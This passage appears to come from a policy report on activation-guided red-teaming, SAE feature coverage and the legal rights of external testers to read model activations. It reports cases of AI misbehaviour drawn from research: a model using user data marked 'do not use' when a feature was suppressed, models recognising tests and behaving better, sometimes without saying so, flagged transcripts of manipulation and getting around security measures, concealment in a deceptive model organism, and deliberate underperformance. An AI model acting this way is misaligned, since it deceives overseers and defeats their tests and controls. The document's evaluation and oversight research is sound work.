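| Strengths | Try other thresholds and find the prompts that activate a feature most | Whether the feature matters for safety, except by guessing from those prompts |
| Labels | Ignore irrelevant features and write prompts for missing ones | Whether the labels are right, and whether the features affect the answers |
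| Permission to steer | Test whether changing a feature changes the answer | Whether any prompt would have the same effect |

Labels could change the result of the constructed test considerably. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 features concern safety, and the run activated 2,000 of them. Coverage of the features that matter would then be 40% rather than 58%. Choosing the relevant features requires judgment. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) had a language model decide which features in a Llama dictionary were relevant to each of several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% to 34.5% across benchmarks.

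The tester could then target the 3,000 safety features that no prompt has activated. Li and colleagues did something similar to fill gaps in training data. They gave a language model the description of a missing feature and had it write several candidate texts. They picked one text that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, then had the model write more with the pair as examples. They kept only the new texts that activated the feature above a threshold. A red-teamer would need feature labels and activation strengths to do this, and would still have to test whether the new prompts made the target model misbehave.

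Richer readings also take more work to interpret. With 64 active features per token, a 500-token prompt produces 32,000 feature strengths, and the whole run produces 320 million. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for research on model internals, describes many SAE features as "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. It proposes averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages. This gives a much shorter list, but it could hide a feature that is active for only a few tokens.

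Steering lets a tester check whether a feature has any effect. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a scenario in which the model had to train a machine-learning system under competitive pressure, with access to user data marked "do not use". The model normally refused to use the data. When Anthropic suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. An external tester who had only the feature's label could only have guessed that it mattered. Even with such features suppressed, however, the model never showed concerning behavior at a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

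### Tests that outsiders could run

Hosted readings would make at least five kinds of test possible outside the developer.

| Test | Least the host must return | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the developer's coverage figure | Count | The developer's prompts, threshold and list of relevant features |
| Comparing two checkpoints | Feature numbers from both | A dictionary that fits both |
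| Searching for features the developer did not choose | Labels | A list of the tester's own concerns |
| Repeating another tester's run | Count | The same prompts, dictionary and settings |
| Tracing an incident to related prompts | Feature numbers and strengths | A log of the incident and the model version involved |

A tester can check a developer's coverage figure by running the developer's prompts through the hosted interface and comparing the totals. The host has to count only the features on the developer's list. If the host also returns feature numbers, the tester can run private prompts and see which relevant features the developer's own tests missed. Bohacek and colleagues did this kind of check on open-weight models, though they measured average strength instead of counting every feature above a threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B, they found that ten benchmarks combined missed 314 concepts,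 about 1% of the dictionary. These included regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining its own limitations. Individually, nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the dictionary. We found no published case of an outsider checking such a figure for a closed model. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI comes closest, though it had no stated right to activations.

To compare checkpoints, a tester runs the same prompts through two versions of a model and lists the features that became active in only one. A count alone could miss the differences, because both versions could reach 58% with different features. Anthropic likens the general approach, called model diffing, to tools that show programmers which 50 lines changed in a million-line program. It used model diffing on snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 and found that, on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the feature for suspicious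 content had become more active over the course of training.

Outsiders have made similar comparisons on open-weight models. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend studied three checkpoints of a Llama model that researchers had trained to conceal a flaw. Features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after the last stage, when the researchers trained the model against red-team prompts. But a feature that accompanies concealment may not come from that training. In an earlier post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, Hoffend found one that separated concealing from confessing answers even more strongly in the original Llama model.

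If the two versions differ a lot, one SAE's dictionary may not fit both. A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, learns a single dictionary for two models. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), standard crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because their training rewards shared features. In an earlier experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a crosscoder found the features of a planted backdoor but could not separate them from many unrelated changes. An external tester should therefore expect a long list of differences, most of them harmless.

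To search for features the developer did not choose, an external tester mainly has to read the labels and make a different list. Bohacek and colleagues found that SWE-Bench, a popular programming benchmark, barely covers compilers or computer security. In another project on open models, Goodfire tried to predict which behaviors a round of training would strengthen or weaken. Ai2, the research institute that develops the fully open Olmo models, reports that one aim of the project was to reveal changes nobody had thought to look for. An external tester could do the same on a closed model, but only for concepts in the supplied dictionary.

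A run is easier to repeat if it counts only features active on the prompt's tokens, because random variation in the model's wording changes a count that includes the answer. A second tester needs both the original prompts and the same SAE dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues analyzed Llama's results with both its own SAE and one from a Gemma model, and the two agreed about broad themes but not about individual concepts. A tester with a different dictionary could therefore confirm that the first run neglected legal subjects, for example, but not that its coverage was 58%.

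We found no published case of a tester repeating another tester's coverage run on a closed model. The closest proposal is *Attestable Audits*, which ties a published result to hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts. A second tester could use those hashes to check that none of these had changed. The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on processors about 100 times slower than a GPU.

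To trace an incident, the host recomputes the activations from the logs and lists the features that were unusually strong. The tester then looks for other prompts that activate the same features and reads the answers. Anthropic has an internal system that works roughly this way. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the system flagged training transcripts in which the activations of chosen features were in their top 1%, which revealed cases of manipulation and of the model getting around security measures. Such a rule always flags some transcripts, even if the model behaves perfectly, so someone still has to read them.

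Developers also trace incidents without using activations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to design new tests. With hosted readings, outsiders could search for related failures themselves if the developer shared the logs.

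### What the tester must verify

The tested model may differ from the one customers use. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes developers' reports that SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. By contrast, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the final weights can behave differently under different safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

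A tester could check whether the public service runs the same model as the hosted one by sending both the same prompts and comparing the answers. This would reveal a large difference but probably not a small one. *Attestable Audits* proposes a stronger check, running the public service in an enclave that loads only the audited model and attaches a signed proof to each answer.

The tester also needs to know that the counts are true. Attestation can show which code produced them, but a tester can catch many errors without it. Suppose A and B are two sets of prompts, and the host starts with an empty record each time. The total can't depend on which set comes first, so

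new(A) + new(B after A) = new(B) + new(A after B)

If A adds 12,000 features and B then adds 8,000, the total is 20,000. If B comes first and adds 15,000, A must then add 5,000. The tester can also send a long prompt and then its first half. In the usual kind of language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the first half should add no features from the tester's own text. (Rounding differences may push an occasional feature over the threshold.)

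A host would have trouble passing these checks with invented numbers but would easily pass them with correct counts from the wrong model. The tester can check the counting software separately by having the host run it on an open-weight model with a public dictionary, such as Gemma 3, and comparing the results with the tester's own counts. The supplied dictionary also needs separate checks, such as a search for missing concepts.

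Finally, the tester's prompts have to stay private. A developer that sees them could train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test prompts had ended up in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. An enclave can hide the prompts and the answers, but the host's record of active features needs the same protection. A developer that saw features for poisons and water supplies become active in that record would know roughly what the tester was looking for.

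### Why high coverage does not prove safety

Feature coverage records which features were active, not how they affected the model's behavior. Steering with certain features changed Sonnet 4.5's behavior, but when Anthropic collected ten answers to each of 100 tempting scenarios without steering, the natural strengths of those features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. Bohacek and colleagues warn that an active concept doesn't imply that the model is competent at it. A prompt can also activate a feature for refusing requests, and the model may still comply.

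A failure can also involve only features that earlier prompts have already activated. In the tiny model, suppose that an English question about how locks work activates "request for instructions" and "locks and keys", and a French fairy tale activates "fiction" and the feature for French. Together they activate all four features of the French locksmith prompt, so it would add nothing to coverage. If the model fails only when the four occur together, the count would not steer the search toward that combination. Counting pairs of features would help in principle, but 50,000 features form about 1.25 billion pairs.

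Coverage also treats a feature as tested after a single prompt. If the model misbehaves in 1% of cases where a feature is active, one prompt that activates it has a 99% chance of missing the problem, and 20 independent prompts have an 82% chance of all missing it. Joshi and colleagues therefore measured both the share of features that were active at least once and the share that at least 20 different prompts activated. A coverage report would be more informative if it gave both figures.

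Another reason for caution is that Ren and colleagues found neuron coverage barely separates errors from harmless noise. The difference in added coverage was only 0.32%, and most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.95) between feature coverage and performance, but they measured model performance after training on the texts. Their result is evidence that coverage helps in choosing training data, which is a different task from finding failures.

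To estimate how often customers will see failures, the tester would need a random sample of real requests. The program in the constructed test looked for unusual prompts, so its 30 failures in 10,000 could be far above or below the rate in ordinary use.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. The constructed run left 3,000 safety-related features inactive, which gives the tester a specific list of subjects to try next. Some of those features may be effectively dead (almost no text activates them), so even a thorough search might never reach 100% coverage.

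## What laws, codes and standards entitle external testers to

An external tester can insist on hosted readings only if a law, a contract or a standard that the developer has accepted provides for them. Discussions of outside testing often conflate three duties: to test a model, to let outsiders test it, and to let those outsiders read its internals. A developer with only the first duty can have its own staff send the locksmith prompt. A developer that also has the second must let an external tester send the prompt, but doesn't have to show the tester anything beyond the refusal.

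The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but the testers can be either the developers' own staff or outsiders. The other two duties appear in a code that developers can choose to sign.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code voluntary in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter assuming it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules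 from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting access to a model. That access is for the regulator and is separate from anything the Code promises to independent testers.

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires developers to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. Red-teaming is one possible method, and the evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Appendix 3.4 lists what the evaluators need, and Appendix 3.5 covers independent external evaluators.

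| | Evaluation teams in general (Appendix 3.4) | Independent external evaluators (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| When they take part | In every full risk assessment | The same, with two exceptions |
| Activations, gradients and logits | "As appropriate" | "Adequate access" under Appendix 3.4 |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks | The same |
| Computing and engineering support | Adequate | The same |
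| Conditions | Security measures suited to the access | Expertise, secure handling of information and confidentiality |
| Records of test runs | No special rule | The developer needs permission to store or analyze them |

Appendix 3.5 has no list of its own, but it provides for outsiders to have adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", so the same list applies to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also interprets the two appendices together, and includes activations, gradients and logits in what external evaluators may receive. This interpretation seems right, and it makes the Code unusually favorable to activation-guided red-teaming.

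Appendix 3.4 of the Code introduces its list with "including, as appropriate", so a developer can argue that activations aren't appropriate for a particular test. Without "as appropriate", evaluators would normally be entitled to everything on the list, because the Code's glossary treats a list that follows "including" as a minimum.

The strength of that argument depends on the risk. Under Appendix 3.2, developers must minimize the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. A tester looking for deception can reply that text alone won't reveal it. For misuse, the same appendix requires evaluators to be at least as capable as the relevant attackers. People attacking a closed model normally can't read its activations, so a developer could say that a tester sending the locksmith prompt doesn't need them either. The tester could answer that this requirement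 is only a minimum.

A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, although it must then take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list doesn't include activations. A developer normally can't delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

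Measure 7.3 may matter more than either list. It requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office what access they gave their own teams and outsiders each. The AI Office can therefore see when a developer's staff read activations and its external testers did not, even if the public can't.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These disclosure duties don't give testers a right of access to models. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

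The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. Members of both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two committees the same day. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

The bill would require every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

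Both could demand the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for their work. The access clauses don't mention activations. A verifier's best basis for requesting them is probably its license application, which has to set out the technologies and methods it plans to use. If the department licensed a verifier whose plan included activation-guided red-teaming, the verifier could argue that it needs activations to carry out the plan. The developer could reply that the verifier's task is to assess safeguards, and that records of the company's own tests are enough.

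For security, a developer could forbid an auditor to take notes or copy anything, which might prevent the auditor from keeping even a list of active features. Security restrictions on a verifier, however, would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would also have to report any material limit on its access at least every six months, sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time. The report would have to include a refusal to share activations if that counted as a material limit.

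The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits or independent verification of catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This could prevent a state from giving testers a clear right to activations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft.

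### Three levels of access

The Code doesn't explain when access to activations is "appropriate". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the term more concrete with three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each corresponds to one of the standards that the Code uses to define it.

| Level | What the tester gets from the model | Standard in the Code | Searches it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
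| AL1 | Text, raw chains of thought, training checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | Best practice | Guided by outputs |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, control over sampling, safety-filter responses and fine-tuning | State of the art | Guided by richer outputs |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and logits, with fuller control over fine-tuning | More innovative | Guided by feature coverage, probes or gradients |

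The levels also differ in the information and time they give testers. AL1 provides basic facts such as the system prompt, while AL3 includes a detailed breakdown of the training data and full reports of the developer's own tests. Testers get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

Activation-guided red-teaming belongs at AL3. Charnock and colleagues count observing neuron activations as grey-box access but don't list it under AL2. However, a coverage-guided search needs little else from AL3. A tester with AL1 access who also receives the number of new features for each prompt could run the search without seeing any training data. Charnock and colleagues allow such mixtures, since a company can choose a different level for each kind of access, but none of their levels includes a feature dictionary.

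They think developers could offer AL2 today, and they suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in ability, when the decision to release depends on the test results. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. That was a reasonable description of practice in January 2026, though Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI has since weakened it a little. It is a poor rule, however, because if access becomes state of the art only once developers grant it, they can keep the standard low by refusing.

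The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. That definition allows a more demanding interpretation, in which the standard is the best tests anyone runs, including those that developers run on their own models.

### The parity principle

Apollo Research and AVERI take this second view. Their parity principle, published in May 2026, compares external testers with the developer's own evaluators. The argument has five premises.

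1. A test is good evidence only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use.
2. Models can recognize tests and may behave better when they do. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in writing that someone was testing them.
3. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In one Anthropic analysis, descriptions of activations showed signs of this 16% of the time, although the model never put it into words.
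4. Some developers look for such awareness in activations, or suppress it by steering, when they evaluate their own models. An outsider who has only text can't repeat or check that work.
5. Developers can provide equivalent access while protecting their security and intellectual property.

Apollo and AVERI conclude that external evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer relied on for its own evaluations. In their view, the developer should be able to refuse only if it shows that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would allow equally good external tests.

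The evidence for premises 2 and 3 is good, though the exact rates depend on imperfect methods. Premise 4 clearly holds for Anthropic, which described such work in its report on Mythos Preview. Premise 5 is partly a forecast, because Apollo and AVERI say someone still has to build the necessary infrastructure.

The exception to the parity principle probably matters more than the rule, because it requires the developer to explain why a tester doesn't need activations. Under the Code, the tester may have to explain why access to them is appropriate. The term "functionally equivalent" also helps both sides, because a tester could accept hosted readings instead of the raw access that employees have.

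If parity were the only rule, a developer that never reads activations in its own evaluations would not have to give external testers access to them. It might then have a reason to avoid such methods, or to describe them as research rather than evaluation. Apollo and AVERI partly address this by separately calling for access to activations by default when a model may be recognizing tests or hiding its abilities.

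Their argument concerns the loss of human control over AI, and deception in particular. Extending parity to all red-teaming would need a different argument, for example that outsiders should be able to check any safety claim with the evidence the developer used to make it.

### Security, cost and a shortage of testers

Developers' most serious objection is about security. Besides the leaks described earlier, Charnock and colleagues mention that a tester who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They propose safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, access only to what a task requires, and logs of everything the tester does.

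Testers need privacy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that people can't fully trust a test's independence or results if the developer can see what the evaluators are doing. The Code's rule on records of test runs addresses part of this, but it mentions only inputs and outputs, not the list of active features.

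The objection about cost is mostly about staff time, because someone has to set up the safeguards, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, often just before a launch. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week, far short of the Code's 20 business days. They suggest that common standards would reduce the time spent on negotiation, and that each developer could appoint one person to deal with evaluators. Neither suggestion removes the cost of delaying a release. Activation readings should add little work for a developer that already has a dictionary and a tool for reading activations, but a developer without them would have much more to build.

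The third objection is that too few people can do this work. The Code exempts developers who can't find suitable testers, so a developer could offer unattractive terms, keep a public call open for 20 business days and report that nobody suitable applied. On the other hand, admitting unqualified testers would waste time and could produce false alarms. The FRONTIER Act has a more practical answer. It would let a licensed verifier subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so a small team that knows how to read activations wouldn't have to audit a whole company. Such teams can also practice on open-weight models before any developer gives them access.

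The Code's independence requirement excludes evaluators that depend on the developer financially, operationally or through their management. Goodfire, for example, might not qualify as an independent evaluator of OpenAI, depending on the terms of the contract between them.

### The evaluators' own standards and Amodei's outline

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all frontier developers to admit independent evaluators. It sets five conditions: independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of "highly privileged employees". More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed it in September.

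Evaluators would get the same relevant systems, data and tools as senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments. This resembles the parity principle, but the two could give different results. If a company's risk team works only from transcripts while a separate research group reads activations for the published safety report, the letter might entitle outsiders only to transcripts. Parity would also entitle outsiders to the activations, because the company's evaluation relied on them.

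The letter also refers to the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have started using. Charnock and colleagues quote its central requirement as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They report that it recommends giving evaluators system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. They do not mention activations. A tester could still claim access to activations under the central requirement when evaluating, say, a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. But if the tester were evaluating the model's tendency to give dangerous instructions, the developer could reasonably say that its answers are sufficient.

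In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would place evaluators inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposals would not by themselves settle whether evaluators could read activations, which would depend on the terms of access. The waiting period could give testers time to check a dictionary, if they were admitted at the start.

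| Instrument | Status | Must developers test? | Must they admit outsiders? | Can outsiders read activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | No | No stated right |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | As appropriate |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Enacted | They must describe their assessments | No | No stated right |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Yes | Yes, above the size thresholds | If reasonably necessary |
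| Parity principle | Proposal | Not its subject | Not its subject | If the developer's own evaluations relied on them |
| Evaluators' letter | Open letter | Not its subject | Yes | If comparable senior staff can |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Not its subject | Not its subject | If the test requires it |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Not settled |

The Code and the paper by Apollo and AVERI both name activations. Neither names feature dictionaries, so a tester who needs one to measure feature coverage has to rely on more general wording. The Code's list ends with "other technical details", which could include a dictionary. Parity with the developer's own access would cover a dictionary if the developer had used it in its own evaluations.

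A right to activations may not be enough for feature coverage if the tester has no dictionary. At the earlier example's rate of 5 million tokens a week, a tester would collect only 2% of the tokens needed to train a dictionary in the Code's 20 business days. A standard could solve this by requiring any developer that has a dictionary for the tested model to supply it or to encode the tester's prompts with it.
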